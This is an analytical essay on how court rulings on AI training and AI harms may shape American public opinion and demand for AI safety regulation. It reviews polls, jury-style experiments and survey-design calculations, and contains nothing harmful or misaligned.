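YouGov polled US adults about AI training in May 2024, before the main rulings. Tyler Loakman and Chenghua Lin surveyed the public and AI practitioners in 2025 for *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*. In October 2026 the Australian Recording Industry Association, a trade body, published a poll on whether Australia should change its copyright law for AI companies (Laguilles, *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*, 2026).

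| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Against | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 12,876 US adults | Training on the open internet, including copyrighted data | 44% | 20% |
| Loakman and Lin | 212 members of the public | Training on public data without copyright holders' explicit consent | 90% | 4% |
| Loakman and Lin | 76 practitioners | The same | 64% | 31% |
| Australian poll | 1,524 Australian adults | Changing the law so that AI companies need no permission | 78% | 9% |

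Opponents outnumber supporters by about two to one among the Americans YouGov surveyed, and by more than twenty to one among the members of the public Loakman and Lin surveyed. Much of this difference is probably due to who took part. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and asked participants to pass the survey on. People who feel strongly about AI are more likely to answer such an invitation. Most participants lived in Europe, and over half were born between 1981 and 1996, so the 90% figure doesn't describe any country's population. Loakman and Lin don't give the month of the survey, so it's unclear whether participants answered before or after the San Francisco rulings of June 2025.

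More surprisingly, about two-thirds of the practitioners opposed training without consent, even though Loakman and Lin suggest that practitioners may find licences a burden and may benefit in their careers from faster research.

Question wording also affects the results. Loakman and Lin's question mentioned explicit consent, which reminds people that someone might have refused. YouGov's question did not, and 36% of its respondents chose neither side. The Australian pollsters asked about keeping an existing rule, which may have raised support for it. Similarly, more Irish smokers supported "the" pub ban than chose a total ban from a list. The trade body also had an interest in the result. Even so, support for the existing rule was at least 65% in every age, gender, income and education group.

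Campaigners have commissioned similar polls. Palstra (2026), in *YouGov poll shows overwhelming majority of Europeans do not want Big Tech*, reports that between 73% and 87% of people in six EU countries opposed companies training AI on personal data without asking first, even if people could opt out later. That poll was about privacy, and people who object to companies using their personal data may not object to them using published novels. Semafor describes a US poll for the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, in which protecting copyright was more popular than US leadership over China in technology.

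Pollsters appear not to have asked a probability sample about training AI on copyrighted work. In a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random, for example from a list of addresses, so volunteers can't skew the result. Without such a sample, we can be fairly sure of the direction of public opinion but not of how strong it is.

YouGov's figures are probably the best guide to how much a ruling could change American opinion. More than a third of respondents took no side, so they would have less of an existing view to give up after a ruling. Party loyalty also gave them little guidance in 2024, when similar shares of Democrats (43%) and Republicans (48%) opposed training AI on the open internet.

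### More use, and more worry

Polls about AI in general have used better samples. The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 2% thought it was too slow. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports almost the same figure, 64%, from an AP-NORC poll in October.

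CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans in a September 2026 poll wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were hopeful about scientific advances but worried about jobs. In a poll for ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos a month later, most Americans thought AI was bad for society and opposed more data centres (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026).

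Americans are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on their own lives. In Pew's survey, 40% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive effect. For their own lives, 31% expected a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

Meanwhile, people are using AI more. The share of adults who told Pew that they interacted with AI at least several times a day rose from 27% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025 and 36% in February 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that use has grown while opinions have soured. This counts against the idea that people will come to approve of AI simply by getting used to it. For example, an office worker may use a chatbot every day because her manager expects it, and resent it more over time.

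None of these questions measures perceived moral legitimacy very well. Someone can think AI is developing too fast and still believe a company has every right to sell a chatbot. People can also expect AI to do society good while thinking a company behaved badly in building it.

### Why people accept some uses and reject others

Public opinion on AI varies greatly by use. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 US adult citizens, 39% supported AI offering investment advice and 34% opposed it. More people opposed than supported AI giving personalised legal advice (45% to 27%) and definitive medical diagnoses (59% to 18%).

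In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) looked for the reasons behind such differences. They recruited 589 US adults, representative of the population in sex, age and political affiliation, and listed 100 things people might do with or to an AI system. Each participant judged 12 of these, chosen at random, first ticking any of five descriptions that applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, reduces accountability) and then rating the act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

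The five descriptions predicted 91% of the variation in average ratings. Risk and benefit alone predicted about 70%, so people weren't only weighing risks against benefits. But participants who dislike a use may tick "risky" or "dishonest" because they dislike it. When the researchers corrected for this by averaging the views of people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, the five descriptions predicted 47%. Individuals also disagreed much more than these figures suggest, since differences between the uses explained only 37% of the variation in individual ratings.

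A ruling might affect some of the five descriptions, although legality is not one of them. A person who hears that a tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake may worry less that nobody is responsible for what chatbots tell customers. In Eriksson and colleagues' model of uses by organisations, if 20 percentage points fewer people think that a use reduces accountability, its predicted rating rises by about 0.2 points on the seven-point scale. If 20 percentage points fewer think that the use is dishonest, the predicted rating rises by about 0.45 points. A ruling against a company could therefore make deployment more acceptable by showing that someone is responsible. However, the model describes correlations, and nobody has tested whether a ruling has this effect.

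People with more experience of AI were also more accepting of it (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match). Eriksson and colleagues think this may be a feedback loop in which people try the uses they find acceptable and then accept them more. They surveyed people only once, so their data can't separate the effect of acceptance on use from the effect of use on acceptance. In the national polls, use rises while opinion worsens, which suggests that use has only a weak effect on acceptance or that something else outweighs that effect.

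Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (not) use AI?*, asked 197 people whether developers should build particular AI systems. About 84% of answers favoured building health tools, such as a nutrition planner, and 59% favoured building systems that would do a human's job. Approval of the systems that would do a human's job ranged from 83% for an IT support specialist to 38% for a primary school teacher. When people rejected a system, they were more likely to argue from principle, for example that a machine has no empathy, than to weigh harms against benefits. A copyright ruling gives someone who objects to AI teachers on principle no reason to change their mind.

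A survey question about "AI deployment" in general combines very different opinions. If a ruling made people more comfortable with image generators but didn't affect their views on AI teachers, answers to the general question might barely change.

### The AI litigation penalty

Suspicion of AI can also affect how people judge a legal dispute. *AI Artists on the Stand* (Avery and Schuster, 2025) asked 397 US residents in July 2023 to imagine being jurors. In the case they read, a company wanted advertisements in the style of the painter Jessica Cassatt. Half the participants read that the company had hired a human designer, and half that it had used an AI image generator. In both versions, the designer or generator drew on a broad knowledge of art that included Cassatt's paintings, and Cassatt sued.

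Participants in both versions saw the same two images side by side, Cassatt's painting and the company's image. They read in the instructions that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style, then rated their agreement with several statements on a scale from 0 to 6.

| Statement or award | Human designer | AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| The two works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| I would sue if I were the artist | 2.50 | 3.36 |
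| As a juror, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |
| It was ethical to create the image | 2.88 | 2.12 |
| Using the image was a fair business practice | 2.91 | 2.05 |
| Average damages | $5,931 | $7,719 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in damages, which came close (p = 0.06). The gap on infringement is about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. In October 2023 Avery and Schuster repeated the main questions with 204 new participants, replacing the large company with a small business. The infringement ratings were 1.95 for the human designer and 2.77 for AI, so hostility to big companies doesn't explain the result.

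In a simulated lawsuit in *The AI Penalty* (Lee and Moshirnia, 2024), people who thought AI had made a picture were more likely to find that it infringed copyright and less likely to accept that it was fair use. Lee and Moshirnia call this an "AI litigation penalty". *When machines invent* (2026) reports a similar experiment on patents, in which participants were more likely to find infringement, and awarded higher damages, when AI had designed the product.

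The penalty may have little to do with law. People also thought the AI work was less beautiful and less creative than Cassatt's. In creative writing experiments described by the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business, readers' ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when they learned that AI was involved. Beliefs about effort may also contribute. Avery and Schuster's participants thought the AI image had taken much less effort than the designer's. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), a study built around an AI art competition, however, people thought that making such art took effort and creativity, but not skill.

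Avery and Schuster treat the difference as a bias, since the pictures were identical. Some participants may instead have reasoned that a machine told to imitate Cassatt would copy her more literally than a person would. Even if mistaken, that reasoning is more than a dislike of AI. Each participant also decided alone, whereas a real jury would hear lawyers and witnesses and then argue about the verdict.

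These experiments concern a company that used an AI generator, so they apply only by analogy to the developers who trained one. Judges decided fair use in *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *ROSS* without a jury, so jurors' suspicions should matter more in trials over infringing outputs or injured users, where they could lead to more defeats for AI companies. Public opinion would then also influence the rulings.

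Lee and Moshirnia's result on fair use bears more directly on training. If ordinary people resist calling an AI-generated picture fair use, a ruling that training is fair use probably contradicts their first instinct.

The penalty may not last. The University of Miami's *AI artwork faces higher legal scrutiny, study finds* quotes Avery as saying "as we get used to AI, our reactions could flip". Avery and Schuster collected their data in 2023, when image generators were still new to most people.

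### Questions asked on both sides of a ruling

Pew asked people in August 2024, before the 2025 rulings, and again in February 2026, after them, how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The wording was the same in both surveys, and so were the results: 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, and 59% had not too much or none.

Between those two surveys, Alsup and Chhabria ruled for developers on training, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, Conway let Garcia's lawsuit proceed, and a jury found against Tesla. Pew interviewed about 5,000 people each time. The margin of error on the change is a little over 2 points, so a large net change is unlikely. Pew did detect a change on another question, where the share with no confidence at all in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 21% to 26%.

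This is the closest thing to direct evidence on AI, but it is weak. The rulings were split, so their effects could have cancelled out. Something else, such as news about jobs, could have lowered confidence while the rulings raised it. The word "responsibly" also covers far more than copyright.

More Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll in March 2026 than in April 2025 that AI did more harm than good in their daily lives and in education. If the June 2025 rulings reassured people about AI, the effect was too small to prevent this increase. But the concerns Quinnipiac lists are about work, politics and the military, which those rulings didn't address.

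Pollsters missed other chances to compare opinion before and after a ruling. Pew interviewed people from 9 to 15 June 2025, just before the San Francisco rulings, but the questions it repeated the following February were about whether people had heard of AI and used it. YouGov appears not to have repeated its 2024 question on training. The research institute Epoch AI (2026) surveyed 2,021 US adults in March 2026, using a panel recruited from randomly selected addresses. In October, less than two weeks after the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS, it surveyed 2,015 people from the same panel. If both surveys had included the same question about training, researchers could have compared opinion before and after the first appellate ruling.

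### How large a poll would have to be

Even that comparison would probably have missed a realistic effect. A ruling that raises approval by 10 points among the fifth of adults who hear of it raises national approval by 2 points. A standard formula gives the number of people a pollster must interview in each of two separate surveys to detect such a change:

n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who approve and d is the size of the change. The number 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.842, where 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. If approval is near 40% and the change is 2 points, n is 2 × 7.85 × 0.24 / 0.0004, or about 9,400 people before the ruling and another 9,400 after it.

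Real polls need more respondents because pollsters weight their results, counting some people's answers more heavily to make the sample resemble the population, which makes the estimates less precise. CBS News (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.7 points for a May poll of 2,064 adults, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 2.2. The poll was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,300. The last column of this table assumes a similar loss of precision, with weighting increasing the variance by half.

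| People in each survey | Smallest change it would usually detect | With weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 points | 7.5 points |
| 2,000 | 4.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 5,000 | 2.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 9,400 | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |

A newspaper that polls 1,000 people before and after a ruling would therefore probably miss even an effect twice as large as the one in the example. If quick national polls like these show "no significant change," they can rule out a dramatic swing in opinion, but not smaller shifts.

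Pollsters can detect a change with fewer respondents when approval is low. At 20%, the level of support for training in YouGov's 2024 poll, detecting a 2-point change takes about 6,300 people in each survey, before allowing for weighting. YouGov interviewed twice that many, so it could make an adequate comparison by repeating its question just before and just after a major ruling.

Interviewing the same people twice also reduces the number of people needed, because most people's opinions are fairly stable. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.7, the number needed at 40% approval falls by 70%, to about 2,800. Some will drop out between interviews, so the researchers would have to start with more.

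Even a poll large enough to detect a change in opinion after a ruling would not show what caused it. If an AI company announced thousands of layoffs the same week, the poll would measure the combined effect of both events.

### A better test

Random assignment would solve that problem. Researchers could combine it with a panel as follows:

1. Before an expected decision, such as Judge Stein's in the OpenAI litigation, they interview a probability sample. They ask whether training is legal, whether it is right, what other people think of it, and how acceptable several specific uses of AI are.
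2. Within days of the decision, they ask the same people what they have heard about it, before telling them anything.
3. They then divide the panel at random into three groups. The first reads a short, accurate account of what the court decided. The second reads the same account with a sentence added on what the court left open, including whether the product is safe. The third reads about an unrelated case.
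4. They repeat the original questions immediately, and again some weeks later in a survey that doesn't mention the first.

Participants are randomly assigned what to read, so news about layoffs should affect all three groups equally. If the first group becomes more accepting of AI in hospitals and the second does not, people had been interpreting permission to train AI as permission to deploy it. The interview is delayed because participants who have just read about a ruling may guess what the researchers want to hear. The delay would also show whether any effect lasts.

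The researchers need about 1,500 people in each group to detect a 5-point difference between two groups with approval near 40%. But some people in the third group will already know about the decision. If 20% do, and the decision has already had its full effect on them, a true effect of 5 points would appear as a gap of only 4 points. The researchers would then need about 2,400 people in each group, or about 7,100 in total.

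The experiment would measure how an accurate account of the ruling changes people's beliefs, and the second step would show how many people had heard about the ruling on their own. Multiplying the two numbers would give only a rough estimate of the national effect, because the people who had heard about the ruling would differ from the rest of the panel. The researchers could improve the estimate by giving more weight to participants who resemble those people in occupation and interest in AI. They could also add a group that reads only a real headline, since many people see nothing more, and explain the full ruling to that group afterwards.

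Researchers could test how rulings affect public opinion before Stein rules. Most people have probably never heard of *Bartz* or *ROSS*, so a team could give one group a true account of a developer's win, another a true account of a developer's loss, and a third neither. Huang's driverless car experiment had no such third group, because everyone in it read something about the law. If approval differed between the first two groups, comparing each with the third would show whether the win had raised it or the loss had lowered it.

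## Whether legal approval weakens demand for safety regulation

Even if a ruling made AI companies seem more legitimate, demand for regulation might not fall. Scholars have given reasons why a ruling could raise or lower that demand. Official approval could reassure people who would otherwise have called for regulation, while a defeat in court could lead the losing side to seek legislation.

Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI ruling changes support for regulation. The research on reassurance and defeat in court mostly concerns electricity prices, environmental policy and gay rights, so it applies to AI by analogy. The direct evidence on AI is one detailed survey, some polls, and what politicians and campaigners did after the rulings.

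### How official approval can calm people

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), which became a chapter of his book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, the political scientist Murray Edelman asked why people who stand to lose from the way governments regulate business so often stay quiet. He argued that some are indifferent or think protest is futile, while others are satisfied. Their satisfaction can come from a real benefit, such as a lower bill, or from a symbol that somebody has dealt with the threat.

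Edelman's (1973) clearest example, in *The State as a Provider of Symbolic Outputs*, is the price of gas and electricity. If private companies raised their prices every year or two without supervision, customers would protest and demand tight regulation or public ownership. Yet he observed that few people complain when a state commission approves the same increases. Economists had found that such commissions typically did little to keep prices down, but customers assumed that prices would be even higher without them.

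Edelman thought this happens when many people are anxious about something and cannot easily tell whether a policy protects them. AI safety fits that description, since hardly anyone outside the companies can judge whether a new model is dangerous. Symbols work less well on people who can see the result for themselves. Residents who want a traffic light know whether they got one, and an illustrator knows whether she has stopped getting commissions. A reassuring ruling should therefore affect bystanders more than the people whose work was used to train the model.

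He also noticed that politicians weaken criticism of a political choice by getting the public to see it as a professional matter. Fair use could have this effect, because a newspaper reader who learns that judges are weighing four statutory factors may decide that the whole subject is for lawyers.

But Edelman argued from examples and did not compare people who had received official reassurance with people who had not. Customers may also have good reason to accept a price rise if they think someone has checked the company's costs. A utility commission exists to protect customers, whereas a judge in a copyright case has no such duty to chatbot users. *Bartz* would calm someone's fears about dangerous AI only if that person mistook a copyright decision for a safety inspection, or at least felt vaguely that the authorities had looked into AI and found nothing wrong.

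### Experiments on voluntary regulation

Better evidence of reassurance comes from experiments on companies that restrain themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), three groups that often demand environmental rules took part: ordinary voters, environmental activists and government officials. Malhotra (2019) describes the procedure:

1. Participants said how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a government ban on plastic packaging for food and drink.
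2. They then read about a voluntary programme. Companies promised to use either 70% recycled material in their plastic containers or only 30%, and either all the companies in the industry had joined or only half.
3. Participants said again how strongly they supported the ban.

Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company took part. Malhotra and colleagues also used simulations to estimate how often supporters of regulation would defeat opponents.

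| Voluntary programme | Simulations in which supporters of regulation prevailed |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies, weak standard | 16% |
| All companies, strong standard | 4% |

The weak standard produced a 52-point reduction, about four-fifths of the strong standard's 64 points. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", perhaps because people see a scheme that covers everyone as a real substitute for a law. These percentages come from a model of political conflict, so they don't mean that participants' support for a ban fell from 68% to 16%.

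Participants answered the same question before and after a description of the companies' efforts, and some may have guessed that the researchers expected them to change their answer. Participants also heard no one call the programme a sham, which activists would do loudly in a real dispute.

Companies that voluntarily put more recycled material in their packaging have done something about the problem, so a voter can reasonably feel that a ban is less urgent. But a developer whose fair use defence succeeds goes on doing what it did before, so the experiments give little reason to expect that *Kadrey* made people less keen on regulation. They apply better to a promise by AI companies to pay for training data or to test their models. Even a weak promise might change many minds if the whole industry made it, whereas one developer's licensing deal with one publisher would probably change few.

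### Whether punishment reassures more than approval

A third theory implies that a company's defeat in court could be more reassuring than its victory. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, note that most people do not choose AI the way they choose a phone. A bank or an employer uses it on them, often without their knowledge, and they could not assess every system even if they knew about it. They can only trust or distrust the rules and enforcement around AI as a whole.

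Knowles and Richards take their account of that trust from the sociologist Anthony Giddens. People trust an institution such as medicine partly because they recognise its symbols, like a doctor's white coat, and partly because its officials have enough power to act. People also need to see rule-breakers punished, or the rules lose their legitimacy. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Knowles said the public doesn't need to know how AI works, only that someone competent is examining it and can impose sanctions.

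On this view, the Miami verdict against Tesla or the order against Air Canada should make people trust AI more, because each showed that a company can be made to pay. A fair use victory doesn't show this, although Alsup's refusal to excuse Anthropic's pirated library might. Knowles and Richards did not test this theory. They think the public is right to distrust AI until regulators can hold companies to account, and they want comprehensive rules that people can see working.

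### How losing in court can help a campaign

A ruling for AI companies might instead strengthen demand for new laws. *Winning Through Losing* (2011), by the legal scholar Douglas NeJaime, draws on the gay rights movement to argue that losing in court can help a cause. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the US Supreme Court upheld a Georgia law against sodomy. Campaigners used the defeat to raise money, recruit supporters and found organisations. Between that ruling and 2003, when the Court reversed itself, they founded at least 21 state advocacy groups, and eleven states decriminalised sodomy.

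NeJaime says that a defeat in court can provoke outrage, win support from sympathetic politicians and make the other side complacent. Campaigners can also tell legislators that the courts have refused to act and that only they can now do so.

Depoorter (2013), in *The Upside of Losing*, adds that a judge who defers to Congress makes this argument stronger. When judges say that a statute binds them, they direct public anger at the people who can change it. He gives several examples from copyright and patent law, including the 1984 case over Sony's video recorder, in which the Supreme Court said it was Congress's job to define how far an author's rights extend. After a victory, supporters may overestimate what the court has done for them and relax.

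The *Bowers* example supports the theory less than it seems to. NeJaime reports that eight of the eleven states that decriminalised sodomy did so through their courts, so most of the success came from finding friendlier judges rather than persuading legislators. The AIDS epidemic was also pushing gay Americans to organise in those years. And a scholar who looks for movements that recovered from a defeat will tend to overlook those that gave up. NeJaime himself says researchers still need to work out when losing helps.

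Copyright owners have fewer alternatives than gay rights campaigners had, because copyright law is federal and they can't turn to state courts. If the US Supreme Court ruled against them, they would have to go to Congress, which might refuse. In the 1980s, film studios that objected to home taping asked Congress for a royalty on video recorders and blank tapes, and did not get it.

### What followed the AI rulings

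On 16 July 2025, three weeks after *Kadrey*, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Republican Josh Hawley discussed the San Francisco decisions at "Too Big to Prosecute?", a hearing on the AI industry's use of copyrighted work.

The law professor Edward Lee used the rulings to argue against legislation in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Lee, 2025). He agreed with both judges that training was highly transformative and said it was fair use on the facts of the two cases. He counted 44 pending lawsuits and advised Congress to "wait and see" how other courts decided them. He also urged caution because the United States was competing with China, which aims to lead the world in AI by 2030.

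A senator who would rather avoid the subject can say that the courts are handling it, so rulings could delay legislation even if no member of the public had heard of them. Lee did not claim that the rulings had reassured voters, and his argument doesn't depend on that.

But Lee stressed that the decisions did not make all AI training fair use. For example, he thought a model that regularly reproduced the works it was trained on might not qualify. He rejected Chhabria's theory of market dilution and Alsup's suggestion that no later use could excuse pirated copies. So he advised waiting as much because the law was unsettled as because the companies had won.

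Five days later, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which would let people sue companies that used their copyrighted work or personal data without consent. The theory of useful defeats predicts this response, but the timing makes the rulings look more important than they were. In April 2024, more than a year before any judge had ruled on generative AI, Adam Schiff, then a member of the House of Representatives, had proposed a bill to make developers disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. Much of the anger in 2025 was also about piracy, and Alsup had ruled against Anthropic on that issue.

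Copyright owners kept suing, and Harfield's count of eight new cases in November 2026 suggests that they had not given up on judges. They had little reason to, since Chhabria had practically told other authors how to beat Meta. The Third Circuit's decision against ROSS in September 2026 also gave them an appellate victory to cite, even if its reasoning turns out not to cover chatbots. Authors have not suffered a clear defeat like *Bowers* in the country's highest court.

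Anthropic's settlement probably reduced the pressure too. Depoorter points out that a campaign that settles gives up the chance of a favourable precedent, and perhaps also the publicity of a defeat. He adds that plaintiffs and the campaigners who back them can want different things. An author may be glad of $3,000 for her book, while an organisation that wants Congress to act might have gained more from a loss that made headlines.

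*License to Learn*, an opinion article in the student magazine Brown Political Review, argues that creators and the public still regard AI training as unfair whatever the courts say, and calls this gap between opinion and the rulings a "tech legitimacy crisis". It offers no survey to show that opinion stayed the same. The article also argues that uncertainty harms artists more than losing would, because a clear loss would at least let them adapt. If that is right, mixed decisions may be the worst outcome for anyone trying to organise artists, because artists can neither celebrate a win nor demand that Congress reverse a defeat.

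### Does trust in AI companies reduce demand for regulation?

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) provides the best available figures on how much demand for regulation would fall if a ruling did make AI companies seem more legitimate. It uses a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023, chosen to match the population in age, sex, race, education, income and region.

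The survey measured support, on seven-point scales, for slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation, and for banning certain things, such as AI smarter than humans and the data centres that could train it. Average support was 4.8 for slowing and 4.7 for bans, both above the midpoint of 4.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how support varied with trust and perceived risk, allowing for age, sex, income, politics and other characteristics. In the table, −0.27 means that when trust is one standard deviation higher, support is 0.27 standard deviations lower. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers differ.

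| | Slowing AI: trust only | Slowing AI: trust and risk | Bans: trust only | Bans: trust and risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | +0.49 | | +0.59 |

People who trusted AI companies were less keen to slow AI down, as the reassurance theory predicts. Controlling for perceived risk removed about half of that relationship, and trust was no longer significantly related to support for bans. Some people may want less regulation because they trust the companies to keep AI safe, and so still care most about the danger.

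Suppose a fair use decision raises trust in AI companies by half a point on the seven-point scale among people who hear of it, but doesn't change their view of the risks. Based on the figures above, their support for slowing AI would fall by about 0.06 points. If only a fifth of adults hear of the decision, the national average would fall by about 0.01 points, which no poll could detect. If some other news lowered perceived risk by half a point, support for slowing AI would fall by about 0.24 points among those who heard it, four times the effect of the ruling on those who heard of it.

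The half-point changes are invented, and the calculation treats correlations as effects. Bullock and colleagues surveyed people once and say they could not test causes. The survey also measured trust in companies to put safety before profit and to control their systems, which is different from believing companies have a right to train on novels.

The result for trust in government is harder to interpret. People who trusted government were more supportive of regulation only after the researchers controlled for trust in companies and in AI. In the raw figures, people who said they trusted governments were less supportive of slowing AI down (a correlation of −0.28), probably because people who trust one institution tend to trust others. The three-question measure in the table also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

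A third possibility, besides reassurance and mobilisation, is that people who hear that a court has ruled for a developer conclude that governments can't control AI companies at all, and stop asking for regulation. Edelman listed this futility among the reasons people stay quiet. A poll would show the same fall in demand whether people had become contented or had lost hope. Pew's finding that more Americans have no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI makes this possibility worth checking.

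### How strong demand is now

MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), published on 2 October, reports that 74% of US voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The poll, for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, came three years after that survey and more than a year after *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The word "bipartisan" may have raised support, since many voters dislike giving power to the other party. The result shows that most voters still wanted regulation after AI companies' legal victories. However, nobody appears to have asked the same question before the June 2025 rulings, so the poll doesn't show whether demand rose or fell after them.

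Familiarity with AI does not seem to remove demand for regulation either. In the survey that Bullock and colleagues used, people with more exposure to AI were somewhat less supportive of slowing it down, but not significantly less supportive of bans. Johns Hopkins researchers reported in June 2026 that frequent AI users wanted regulation too.

Survey questions about slowing or banning AI can miss support for milder rules. Someone who comes to see AI as legitimate will probably oppose a ban, but may want safety tests, incident reports and warnings for parents as much as before. Greater legitimacy could therefore change which rules people want without reducing how much regulation they want overall.

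### Copyright politics and safety politics

Safety campaigners want companies to test their models and report accidents, which fair use rulings don't address. A developer's copyright win therefore doesn't rebut the campaigners' arguments or give them a defeat to be angry about.

Safety regulation can develop separately from copyright rulings, as it did in California. SB 53, the state's main AI safety law, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who raise concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. The legislature's stated reasons relied on an expert report that Newsom had commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. They did not rely on *Bartz* or *Kadrey*, which were decided three months before he signed the law.

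A copyright ruling also provides no argument for or against the companies' commitments in the White House accord of September 2026, which include internal safety teams and outside auditors, as Reuters reported in December. The accord resembles the voluntary programmes in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments much more closely than any court case does. If those results carry over to AI, promises that covered all the leading companies could weaken demand for binding rules, even if the promises were modest. Anyone who later finds that demand has fallen would have to consider the accord as a cause before attributing the drop to the courts.

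Copyright and safety overlap in places. Hawley's subcommittee held hearings on AI training in July 2025 and on chatbots and children that September, and Hawley and Blumenthal sponsored bills on both subjects. A senator who is angry about one may be more willing to act on the other. Artists who lose in court might join a wider campaign against AI companies, bringing safety groups members and publicity. If they win, they might stop campaigning, because any licence fees they receive would give them some interest in the industry doing well. Rules that make companies disclose their training data could help both campaigns.

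Lawsuits over harm to users are more obviously connected to safety laws. Megan Garcia, whose son died after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, spoke at the September hearing. She had also supported a California bill, SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a plan for users who mention suicide, and to remind children that they are talking to a machine.

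Judge Conway's order in Garcia's case is unlikely to have prompted the California law. Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January 2025, four months before Conway let the lawsuit proceed. By then Garcia had already sued and newspapers had told her son's story. Legislators seem to have responded to his death and to Garcia's public accusation, which she could make without a judge agreeing with her. The order may have helped later by making her claims look serious, but the bill's supporters could have made nearly the same case without it.

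Rulings about harm should still matter more for safety regulation than rulings about fair use, because they concern danger, the strongest predictor of support in Bullock and colleagues' survey. It is less clear whether they increase or reduce demand for regulation. A jury that finds a chatbot defective gives parents a reason to fear similar products. But the verdict also shows them that a court can make a company pay, which Knowles and Richards would expect to increase trust, and some parents may decide that lawsuits protect them enough. If a judge dismissed such a case because no existing law covered chatbots, parents would still have a reason to be afraid but couldn't rely on the courts for a remedy. That ruling seems more likely than any other court decision about AI to make people ask their legislators for regulation.
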